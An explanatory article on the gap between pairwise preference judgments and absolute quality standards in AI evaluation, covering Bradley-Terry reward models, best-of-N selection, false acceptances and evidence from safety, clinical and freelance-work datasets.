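# Relative preference and absolute quality standards in AI oversight

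## What does a comparison say about an answer, and what does it leave open?

People who build AI systems judge the outputs in two ways. A relative judgment ranks outputs against each other, while an absolute judgment holds a single output to a fixed standard, such as whether it is correct or safe enough to send. Developers of language models (AI systems that write text in reply to a request, called a prompt) rely heavily on relative judgments in both training and testing, partly because comparing two answers seems easier than grading one. But a ranking can be correct even when every output in it is wrong or dangerous.

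Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller she can take in a day, and the safe limit for this invented drug is 100 mg. The system drafts two answers, one recommending 300 mg and the other 900 mg. A pharmacist asked which answer is better correctly picks the first, since three times the limit is less dangerous than nine times. If the system then sends that answer, the patient takes an overdose. The pharmacist was asked only which answer was better, so she had no way to report that both were dangerous.

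### Who judges, and for what purpose

The pharmacist is acting as a judge, a person or model that evaluates another model's outputs. The two drafts are her candidates, the outputs she sees for the same prompt. Judges are often language models, and often weak judges, meaning they are less capable at the task than the model they evaluate. People also use "weak judge" for any small model that acts as a judge.

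A pairwise comparison judges which of two candidates is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a well-known prompt that lets an AI judge choose the first answer, choose the second, or call a tie. A judge that recognised both dosage answers as dangerous could still only choose the 300 mg answer or call a tie, which is also the verdict it would give two excellent answers.

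An absolute judgment gives a single candidate a score or a pass or fail. A pass or fail depends on an acceptability threshold, the level of quality or safety below which a candidate should be rejected even if it is the best available. A set in which no candidate reaches the threshold, such as the two dosage answers, is an all-bad set.

Comparisons are used mainly in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early model trained on comparisons. Labellers ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model, which gives outputs a numerical score, to predict which output the labellers would prefer. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produced outputs with higher scores. This procedure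 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model can also select outputs without any further training. In best-of-N, the system generates N candidates for a prompt, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. The dosage case is best-of-2 with a pharmacist in place of the reward model.

Comparisons are also used to rank whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, people compare answers from different models, and their votes are used to rank the models. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports that the site at one point had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had been in over 26,000 comparisons on average.

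A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it gives dangerous advice rarely enough, and ranking first against other models does not settle that. Ouyang and colleagues collected both comparative and absolute evidence. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. They also rated each output from 1 to 7 and flagged harmful content such as denigration of a protected group. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the input, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, about half GPT-3's rate of 41%. The 85% preference rate cannot show whether making things up that often is tolerable, because that depends on how the model will be used.

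### The Bradley-Terry model and its free constant

Most reward models turn comparisons into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had studied a similar one in 1929, as *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) notes. The idea suits sports teams. Each team has a hidden positive strength p, and team A beats team B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strength is written as an exponential, p = e^r, the formula becomes

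P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For language models, the "teams" are answers to a prompt x, and r is the reward model's output. For each recorded comparison, training computes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the judge's chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Training then adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss.

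Now add some number c(x), which may depend on the prompt but not on the answer, to the score of every answer to that prompt. The difference becomes

[r(A) + c(x)] − [r(B) + c(x)] = r(A) − r(B).

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss, because the constant cancels when two answers are compared. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence* and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

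In the dosage case, suppose one reward model gives the 300 mg answer a score of 2 and the 900 mg answer a score of 1, while another gives them −2 and −3. Both predict that 73% of judges will prefer the 300 mg answer, and both incur a loss of 0.31 on each judge who does. The table compares these models with a different kind, which learns from pass or fail labels on single answers and for which σ(r) is the estimated probability of a pass.

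| Scores (300 mg, 900 mg) | Comparison model: chance a judge prefers 300 mg | Pass/fail model: chance 300 mg is acceptable | Pass/fail model: chance 900 mg is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 73% | 62% | 38% |
| −2, −3 | 73% | 12% | 5% |

For the pass/fail model the three rows are three very different opinions about the drug. For the comparison model they are the same opinion.

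Collecting more comparisons does not show whether either answer is acceptable. With the acceptability threshold at zero, the two answers could have true scores of 2 and 1, making both fine, or −2 and −3, making both dangerous. If a thousand pharmacists were asked which answer is better, about 730 would pick the 300 mg answer in either case. Any particular pattern of votes is equally likely in both cases, so an observer who began with even odds between them would end with even odds. Comparisons with a third answer that recommends 600 mg would place it somewhere between the other two, but all three scores could still be higher or lower by the same amount.

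Extra votes do make the estimate of the order more precise. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, Li (2026) finds that about 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate how often a model's ordering agrees with a reference ordering, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. This agreement rate is a sound measure of ordering, but a reward model gets full credit on the dosage pair for ranking 300 mg above 900 mg, whether or not 300 mg is a correct dose.

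Asking for richer comparisons does not recover the threshold either. The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limitation, but a tie would only rank two answers as equal. Recording the strength of a preference does not recover the threshold. Lambert describes a variant from Meta's Llama 2 in which the loss includes a margin, the difference between two ratings. Ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3, as do ratings of 4 and 1, so the margin omits how high the ratings were even though the annotators supplied that information. Pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one in every comparison does not help. Lambert points out that a model trained this way is still a Bradley-Terry model, and its loss still depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

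Statisticians have long known about the free constant and fix it by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends requiring the scores to sum to zero, because that minimises the total variance of the estimates. This constraint is harmless for a league table, but it produces the middle row of the table above, where the 300 mg answer has a positive score only because it was compared with something worse.

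A reward model trained on comparisons gives relative scores, even when it takes one answer and returns one number that looks like a grade. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for visual generation, calls this format pointwise scoring, as opposed to pairwise scoring, where the model sees both candidates at once. Running a single pointwise score of 2 through the sigmoid gives 88%, but this is not the probability that the answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that using such scores as a safety gate requires a further calibration step to turn them into probabilities.

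### Scores for different prompts

Since c(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, a reward model may score the 300 mg answer at 2 and a sound answer about train times at −1. It can do this and still fit the comparisons perfectly, because nobody compared a dosage answer with a timetable answer. A rule such as "send anything that scores above zero" would then send the answer that recommends an overdose and withhold the sound answer about train times.

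*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures the extent of this problem in six open reward models of seven to eight billion parameters, by calculating what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with human helpfulness ratings, the share was 34% to 64% for the reward models and about zero for the human ratings. Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 46% and 50% even though they graded each answer from 0 to 4, so asking an AI judge for an absolute score does not by itself remove the problem.

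The same paper also tested whether a cut-off carries over from one dataset to another. The cut-off was a score that kept the top 30% of answers in one half of HelpSteer, an older dataset. It kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but on HelpSteer2 it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may be legitimate, since the two datasets differ in where the answers came from and who rated them, and the newer answers may be better. But someone who had only the scores could not tell whether the answers were better or the scale had shifted.

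Raw scores are still of some use for comparing answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also pooled the HelpSteer answers and kept the 30% with the highest raw scores. These answers had a mean helpfulness between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average that the same model gave to a set of reference answers to that prompt, which preserves the ranking within each prompt but removes much of what is specific to the prompt. Selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the quality of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. On IFEval, where a program checks whether each answer obeyed its instructions, the share of selected answers that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

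So the part of the score that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free carried useful information. The three models in the group that had learned from absolute ratings do not fully explain this, because the two largest losses on HelpSteer belonged to models with pairwise training. A plausible reason is that the same network scores every prompt, and features that make one answer better than another within a prompt also vary usefully between prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee that networks will generalise this way, so a deployer would have to check it for each use.

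A further experiment in *Poolwise* more clearly separates the ability to rank answers within a prompt from the ability to pick good answers from a whole pool. *Poolwise* trained small reward models on the same data, some with a term that pulled each prompt's average score towards its average human rating and some without it. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without the term ranked answers within a prompt slightly better, getting 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%. But the answers they picked from the whole pool had human ratings 0.118 points lower than those picked by the models with the term. A developer who chose between these models by pairwise accuracy alone would therefore choose the worse one for picking answers from the pool.

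### The argument that order is enough

There is a reasonable case that none of this matters much. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model's purpose is to find good outputs, and that it only has to rank outputs correctly to do this. Formally, for any two prompt-answer pairs with true rewards r₁ and r₂ and learned rewards r̂₁ and r̂₂, they require that (r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0, meaning that the learned and true rewards always agree on which pair is better. Any transformation of the learned rewards that keeps their order is acceptable, even if the predicted preference probabilities are quite wrong. For example, adding 100 to every score or doubling them all doesn't change which candidate best-of-N selects.

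To test the idea, Sun and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model with ordinary classifiers that look at one answer at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. They ran more than 12,000 set-ups across six base language models and two datasets, and used the resulting scores to pick the best of 500 candidate answers. The classifiers generally did better, although Bradley-Terry was still ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is decent evidence that the Bradley-Terry formula isn't necessary, but it doesn't show whether the chosen answers were acceptable, because they measured improvement over the base model, as scored by another reward model that stood in for human judges. On that measure, a move from −3 to −2 counts as much as a move from 1 to 2.

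Their requirement also goes beyond what ordinary comparisons supply, because it covers answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues found that comparing answers across prompts improved the resulting reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. Such comparisons relate the separate constants c(x) to one another. If they link all the prompts, only one constant remains for the whole scale, but the comparisons still do not show where on that scale acceptable answers begin.

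The order of answers is not quite enough for training a model, as opposed to picking among answers. Sun and colleagues state their claim for methods that sample and select, and for bandit problems, in which a system makes one choice per situation. RLHF usually also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and then the size of the gaps between scores matters. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that would beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. With a transformation that keeps the order but flattens the top of the scale, the factor is 1.01. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that a reward model whose scores vary too little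 makes training slow, however accurate its ranking.

However, the level of the scores doesn't affect the result of this kind of training, just as it doesn't affect the comparisons. In the formula Zhao derives for the ideal result, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies all of these products by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the 300 mg answer over the 900 mg answer by about 2.7, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or −2 and −3.

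Whether a ranking is enough to choose an output therefore depends on what else the system could do. If it must return one of the candidates, the best choice is the top-ranked one, wherever the threshold lies. Similarly, a student taking a multiple-choice test with no penalty for wrong answers should always mark the option most likely to be correct. A ranking is also enough if somebody already knows that at least one candidate is acceptable, because a correct ranking then has an acceptable candidate at the top. In both cases Sun and colleagues are right, and locating the threshold would be wasted effort.

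The argument fails once the system has a third option, such as declining to answer, passing the question to a pharmacist or generating new candidates. If declining has a value of 0 on the true scale and the two dosage answers have values of 2 and 1, the system should send the first. If the answers have values of −2 and −3, it should decline, even though the comparison between them is the same. Sending the first answer in the second case would be a false acceptance, the approval of an unacceptable candidate, and a system can make this error even if all its comparisons are correct. Passing the question on has drawbacks and a second attempt may fail, so the values of these options will not be exactly zero, but the system still has to weigh them against the absolute worth of its best candidate.

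One response is to include rejection or abstention as an option in the comparison. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets the labeller reject every candidate, an outside option with a reward set at zero. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) makes abstention one of the candidates and prefers it to any attempted answer when the question cannot be answered from the source documents. It treats two attempted answers to such a question as a tie and discards ties, so neither attempt earns credit for being less wrong than the other.

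Wang and colleagues define a good answer as one that beats a chosen reference answer, so the standard depends on the reference. For harmlessness they use a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", which is a sensible minimum standard for the dosage question. For helpfulness they sample 64 answers from the model itself and estimate the score that 85% of its answers fall below. If all 64 recommend an overdose, an answer can exceed that score by recommending a smaller overdose.

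## How often is every candidate unacceptable?

A correct ranking puts an acceptable candidate first whenever the set contains one, so how much the lack of an absolute quality standard matters in practice depends on how often every candidate is unacceptable.

Few studies directly measure how often every answer in a set is unacceptable. Most report how often single answers fail, which only puts bounds on this rate. If answers come in pairs and a share f of all answers fails, the share of pairs in which both fail is between 2f − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and f, depending on how often failures occur together. It reaches f when they always do. If 30% of answers fail, both answers fail in 0% to 30% of pairs. If 90% fail, the range is 80% to 90%.

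### Why failures come together

The candidates for a prompt often come from a single model and share its faults. A model that has learned the wrong limit for the painkiller will recommend an overdose in nearly every draft, though the drafts will differ in wording and perhaps in the size of the overdose. If failures were independent, generating more candidates would soon solve the problem, because a model that fails 30% of the time would fail four times in a row with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

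Let q(x) be the probability that an answer to prompt x fails. If the model draws N answers independently, they all fail with probability q(x)^N, and the share of sets in which every answer fails is the average of q(x)^N over the prompts. For two or more answers, this average is larger than the overall failure rate raised to the power N, unless the model is equally likely to fail on every prompt.

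The table shows how large the difference can be for two invented models that both fail 30% of the time. One is equally likely to fail on every prompt. The other always fails on a tenth of the prompts and fails 22% of the time on the rest.

| Candidates per prompt | All fail: every prompt equally hard | All fail: a tenth of prompts hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% |
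| 16 | less than 0.000001% | 10% |

When the hopeless prompts are included, adding candidates cannot bring the share of all-bad sets below 10%. A developer who knew only the 30% failure rate could not tell which column applied.

Candidates from different models help to the extent that the models have different faults, but some prompts are hard for all of them.

### Pairs of unsafe answers in safety data

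Safety training datasets are a good place to look for sets in which every answer is bad, because many of their prompts ask for something harmful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from Peking University with 166,800 comparisons. Annotators, helped by GPT-4, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They then judged which answer in each pair was more helpful and, separately, which was safer.

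In one published example, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both answers describe methods of attack and are labeled "unsafe" and "severe harm", but the annotation still marks one as safer. The guidelines require annotators to order two answers even when their level of harm is the same, unless the content is very similar. In a similar example from the helpfulness guidelines, both answers explain how to steal corporate secrets, and the shorter one is preferred for being concise.

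In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how common such pairs are. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the safety of every answer in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They describe the "chosen" answer in each PKU-SafeRLHF pair as the safer of the two, so they used that dataset's safety comparison rather than its helpfulness comparison. GPT-4o-mini labelled 82.2% of these chosen answers unsafe.

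In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rejected answer was safe in only 2.1% of pairs, so an unsafe answer beat a safe one in at most 2.1% of pairs. Any other unsafe winner beat another unsafe answer. Kumar and colleagues, who report these figures, call the dataset's safety labels "effectively inverted", but the figures suggest the problem is pairs in which both answers were unsafe. They also report how many pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, the only kind they kept for training. Subtracting these from all the pairs with an unsafe rejected answer gives the exact number in which both were unsafe.

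| Labels from GPT-4o-mini | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The share of pairs in which both answers are unsafe does not depend on which answer counts as chosen. If Kumar and colleagues had used the helpfulness comparison for the same pairs, the 81.9% figure would have been the same.

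The HH-RLHF column shows the opposite of PKU-SafeRLHF, where a chosen answer can be unsafe. GPT-4o-mini labelled 87.2% of the rejected HH-RLHF answers safe, and most pairs contain two safe answers. Kumar and colleagues explain that rejection in this dataset reflects lower helpfulness. In their example, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the annotators preferred an answer that seemed willing to help over a polite refusal.

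HH-RLHF also gives some evidence that failures cluster. About 6.6% of the chosen answers and 12.8% of the rejected ones were unsafe. If the two were independent, both would be unsafe in 0.8% of pairs, but the actual share was nearly six times as high. Some of this excess will come from the prompts, since a request for something dangerous makes both answers more likely to be unsafe, and some will come from faults the answering models shared. These figures don't show how much each contributed.

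The 82% for PKU-SafeRLHF relies on GPT-4o-mini's judgments, and the model does not seem overly strict. Kumar and colleagues checked it against human labels on 200 answers and found 93% agreement. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had passed an answer that people considered unsafe. However, those 200 answers were models' responses to other sets of prompts, so GPT-4o-mini could still make a different kind of error on PKU-SafeRLHF.

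The dataset's own labels give reason to doubt that 82% of all pairs had two unsafe answers, which would mean that at least 82% of all answers were unsafe. Ji and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool on labelled answers. It caught 5% of the unsafe answers, wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe ones, and was right 53% of the time overall. Those results are possible only if about half of the test answers were unsafe. The results for Google's Perspective API imply the same proportion.

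So the two sets of labels disagree unless they cover different material, which they may well do, since the audit covered only about a quarter as many pairs as the full dataset. If the test answers were typical of the dataset, the dataset's own labels would imply that both answers are unsafe in at most about half of the pairs. The 82% is best read as the share of audited pairs in which GPT-4o-mini labeled both answers unsafe.

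Other counts also suggest that pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer are a minority. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports 51,166 such pairs among the more than 300,000 comparisons in an earlier release of PKU-SafeRLHF, or at most 17%. The rest had two safe answers or two unsafe ones, in unknown proportions. Meta reported that both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons it collected for Llama 2.

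None of these shares describes ordinary use. Ji and colleagues had models write most of the prompts, under instructions to violate safety guidelines. The models that answered had learned instruction-following from a general dataset and had no dedicated safety training. A modern chatbot would refuse many of the same requests, and most of its users never make them. The datasets do show that in a large collection of safety comparisons, the winner can often be unsafe. Ji and colleagues recorded a safety label for each answer, so users of the data can find the pairs with an unsafe winner, which the comparisons alone would not reveal.

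### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test in medicine, with expert judges and less contrived questions. It analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. The study included more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries and answers from 13 models. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 counted as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or was dangerous.

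The most preferred model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second in preference and failed in 7.2%. The gap was wider on accuracy, where GPT-OSS-120B failed in 18.4% of ratings and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5.1%. A hospital that chose the top model in the preference ranking would have had the highest harmlessness failure rate of the 12 models listed.

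That comparison has some weaknesses. The confidence intervals for the two models' preference scores overlap, so the clinicians' apparent preference for GPT-OSS-120B may be due to chance. The models were also tested on different cases, because each specialty chose models relevant to its own work. Models that can read images were tested on many electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which proved very hard. Neither of the top two models was tested on ECGs, so ECGs do not explain the gap between them, but other differences in their cases might.

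Across the 12 models, the rankings by preference and by harmlessness failures are almost unrelated. The rank correlation calculated from the published table is about 0.06, where 1 would mean the two orders matched and −1 would mean they were reversed. Elhassan and colleagues report −0.64 for their plot of preference against failures, but the table does not reproduce that figure. Because the cases differ so much between models, neither figure is much evidence of how a fair ranking would look.

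Votes on individual pairs avoid most of this difficulty, because the same clinician judged both answers to the same case. Elhassan and colleagues report that in 46.0% of 5,162 votes, the winner scored no higher on harmlessness than the loser. This figure combines the 4.0% of votes in which the winner scored lower with the 42.0% in which the scores were equal. The ties include pairs of dangerous answers as well as pairs of perfectly safe ones, where the clinician had good reason to decide on other grounds. The 46.0% figure does not separate these cases.

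The remaining 54.0% of votes went to the answer with the higher harmlessness score. So when the two scores differed, the clinician chose the safer answer 93% of the time. The same calculation for accuracy gives 97%. Some of this agreement may come from clinicians making their scores fit their votes. Even so, these numbers give little reason to think clinicians were poor at choosing the safer of two answers. The larger problem is that a vote for an answer scored −1 over one scored −2 counts as agreement between preference and safety, even though both answers failed.

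Elhassan and colleagues put more weight on presentation. They found that an answer's length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than its harmlessness and accuracy did, with a fit of 0.59 against 0.55, where higher is better. The two groups of features overlap heavily, since all the features together reached only 0.73. Completeness can also affect safety, because an incomplete answer may leave out a warning sign. The result is therefore weak evidence that style misled the clinicians.

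They then built a safety-adjusted ranking by reversing each vote in which a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model again. Several of the more cautious models moved up, while some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. The order changed even though the adjustment reversed at most about 6% of the votes with full ratings. The preferred answer scored lower on harmlessness in 4.0% of those votes and on accuracy in 2.1%.

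The adjusted ranking still only compares models with each other. If a clinician scores two answers −2 and −1 and prefers the second, the adjustment doesn't change the vote, and the model that wrote the second answer gets full credit for a win. The failure rates are more useful for judging whether the top model is safe enough, and Elhassan and colleagues recommend reporting them directly.

Those rates varied enormously by specialty. The share of answers that failed on harmlessness or accuracy was 0.5% in endocrinology (of 218 answers), 3.6% in reproductive health (of 2,084), 38.2% in pathology (of 1,360) and 89.9% in ECG interpretation (of 1,226). At the ECG rate, at least about 80% of pairs would contain two failed answers, however the answers were paired. A cardiologist comparing two ECG readings would therefore usually have no acceptable option, which would almost never happen to an endocrinologist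 comparing two answers.

The ECG figure needs some caution because it depends on how one counts a failure. Broken down by model, the ECG failure rates in the same paper are only 35% to 53%. Of the ECG failures, 86.9% failed on accuracy and 24.4% on harmlessness. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read ECGs much better. The difference between specialties is more reliable than any single figure.

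Harmlessness failures rose from 22% to 37% on longer, harder case descriptions, while the refusal rate stayed close to 1.5%. A model that declined hard cases would give the clinician at least one safe response. Because these models nearly always attempted an answer, every candidate is more likely to be unacceptable in the cases where mistakes are easiest to make.

### Paid freelance work

For longer tasks, the clearest evidence comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that reports both a relative and an absolute measure. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data visualisations. A professional had already completed each one, typically in about 11 hours. The researchers gave the same instructions and files to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, and asked people to evaluate the results.

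The absolute measure is the automation rate, the share of projects that an agent completed at least as well as the professional. When the index launched in October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 0.8%.

The relative measure is an Elo score, which comes from a chess rating system that works much like Bradley-Terry. Evaluators saw two agents' results for the same project and judged which was closer to something a reasonable client would accept. If both were acceptable, they compared overall quality instead. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, on a scale that sets the human professionals at 1,000. The 98-point gap means evaluators would prefer Manus's result to Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 64% of the time.

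In almost all of those wins, one failed attempt beat another. At most 3.3% of projects had an acceptable result from either of these two agents, so both failed in at least 96.7% of the comparisons between them. The automation rates of all six agents add up to 10.5%, so at least 89% of projects had no acceptable attempt from any agent. Even a perfect ranking of the six attempts would have left a client with nothing usable on those projects.

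Mazeika and colleagues had a good reason to compare failures: the Elo scores could show that newer models were getting closer to acceptable work, even though every agent was close to zero on the absolute measure. Anyone tracking progress needs that information, but it can't replace the automation rate for deciding whether to hire an agent.

By July 2026 the best automation rate had risen to about 16%, so the leading agent still failed to produce an acceptable result for roughly 84% of the projects. The index covers only certain kinds of freelance work and favours visual and audio projects, where the agents of 2025 often could not check their own output. The causes of failure included corrupted files, missing parts and a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Several agents shared these weaknesses, which helps explain why pooling their attempts would have gained so little.

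The automation rate is a comparison, since evaluators judged each AI result against the professional's. It can serve as an absolute measure because the professional's work is known to satisfy the client, so an AI result that ties with it is good enough too. This fixes the free constant that comparisons between two AI results leave open. The standard may be stricter than necessary, though, because a result could fall short of professional work that was far better than the client needed and still be usable.

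Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. For one of their other measures, Mazeika and colleagues checked every result that evaluators had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard when successes are so rare.

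Even if the success rate were much higher, we could not work out from it alone how often every attempt fails. Suppose a coding model writes changes that a software project's maintainer would accept half of the time, and the maintainer asks for four attempts at each task. All four would fail on about 6% of tasks if the failures were independent, and on 50% if the model always failed on the same tasks. The true figure lies between the two, and finding it would require grading several attempts at each task.

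### Votes that reject both answers

Public comparison sites could measure how often both answers are bad in everyday use. Chatbot Arena has let voters answer "both are bad" as well as pick a winner or call a tie, and some annotation schemes have a similar "neither response is valid" label. The share of such votes gives a rough estimate of how often both models disappoint the person who asked. But Chatbot Arena's early published ranking code counted "both are bad" as an ordinary tie, so the ranking did not distinguish two bad answers from two equally good ones.

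Even a careful count of these votes would probably miss many of the worst cases. A voter can easily reject two answers that ignore the question or refuse a reasonable request. The patient in the dosage example would find it much harder to reject both answers, because she did not know the limit she was asking about. Shown 300 mg and 900 mg, she might well pick whichever answer was better explained.

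## What happens when a system picks the best of several bad answers?

Best-of-N returns an answer even when all N candidates are bad. A developer can add a check that withholds the winner unless it looks good enough, but each extra candidate gives the check another chance to make a mistake.

### More candidates, more chances to err

Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of bad answers, and a system generates 32 answers to the dosage question, all recommending an overdose. If the check's errors are independent, the check rejects all 32 with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%. The system therefore has about an 81% chance of sending an answer that recommends an overdose, compared with 5% if it had generated only one.

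The errors are rarely independent, because the drafts tend to repeat the same mistake. Suppose the mistake is plausible on a tenth of prompts, and the check passes half of the bad answers on those prompts and none on the others. It still passes 5% of bad answers overall, but the chance that at least one of 32 bad answers to a prompt passes is now only about 10%. For a given average error rate, shared errors therefore make false acceptances less common than the 81% calculated for independent errors. They also make the remaining ones harder to prevent, because a second check doesn't help if it misses the same plausible mistakes.

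*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A judge picked at random accepted 51% of the wrong answers, ten times the rate in the example above. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% if the judges had erred independently at the 51% rate. A majority vote over nine judge calls did no better, accepting 53% of the wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same majority vote cut wrong acceptances by a quarter, so the overlap between judges' errors depends a lot on the material.

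### Why false acceptances rise on hard prompts

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), Hyung Gyu Rho and Sian Lee define a false acceptance as a case where the highest-scoring candidate is bad but still scores above the cut-off. They argue that on hard prompts, where the model rarely produces an acceptable answer, false acceptances become more likely as the number of candidates (N) grows.

They consider what happens when the system generates one more candidate. A bad candidate can create a false acceptance but cannot undo one, because either the old winner stays or the new bad answer replaces it with a higher score. Only a good answer can undo a false acceptance, and good answers are rare on a hard prompt.

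Rho and Lee limit this claim to values of N that are not too large. Once one bad answer has passed the check, more bad ones make little difference, but good ones still turn up occasionally. The table shows this for an invented prompt on which 1% of answers are good. The check passes every good answer and 5% of the bad ones, and its errors are independent.

| Candidates | False acceptance if good answers always outscore bad ones | False acceptance if the system picks at random among answers that pass |
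|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 31% | 32% |
| 32 | 58% | 72% |
| 128 | 28% | 83% |
| 300 | 5% | 83% |

False acceptances peak at about 35 candidates and then decline if good answers always outscore bad ones, but they never decline if the scores cannot separate good from bad among the answers that pass. The figures for random picking come from a formula Iyengar derives: the chance of sending a right answer equals the chance that at least one answer passes, multiplied by the share of passing answers that are right. That share is 17% here, so even unlimited sampling would send a right answer only 17% of the time.

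Picking answers with a real reward model can work better or worse than picking at random, since some bad answers score very highly. Iyengar also proves that when a system always picks the highest-scoring answer, its success rate approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are right, as the number of candidate answers grows. A reward model could be accurate on most answers and still be inaccurate at the top of that range.

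Extra candidates do help in one way on hard prompts. When good answers always outscore bad ones, going from 1 to 32 candidates raises the chance of sending a good answer from 1% to 28%, but it also raises the chance of sending a bad one from 5% to 58%. That trade-off may be acceptable for party invitations, but it is far too dangerous for drug doses.

### A score measured against rejection

A cut-off needs a meaningful zero, and scores learned from pairwise comparisons don't have one. Rho and Lee supply one by letting the labeller reject every candidate. They borrow this "outside option" from the economist Daniel McFadden's models of choice, in which a shopper, for example, can leave without buying anything.

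In their model each option has some value to the labeller, made up of a fixed part and random noise, and she picks the option with the highest total. Rejecting everything is one of the options. Its fixed part, C(x), is the standard that answers to prompt x have to meet. The score R of an answer is its own fixed part minus C(x), so rejection has a score of exactly zero. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities for two answers are

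P(choose A) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

The 1 in each denominator is e^0, the contribution of the rejection option. Dividing the top formula by the bottom one and taking the logarithm gives

R(A) = log[P(choose A) / P(reject both)].

An answer's score is therefore the log-odds that a labeller chooses it rather than rejecting every answer. The table applies this to the two dosage answers.

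| Scores (300 mg, 900 mg) | Choose 300 mg | Choose 900 mg | Reject both | Share for 300 mg among those who choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| −2, −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% | 73% |

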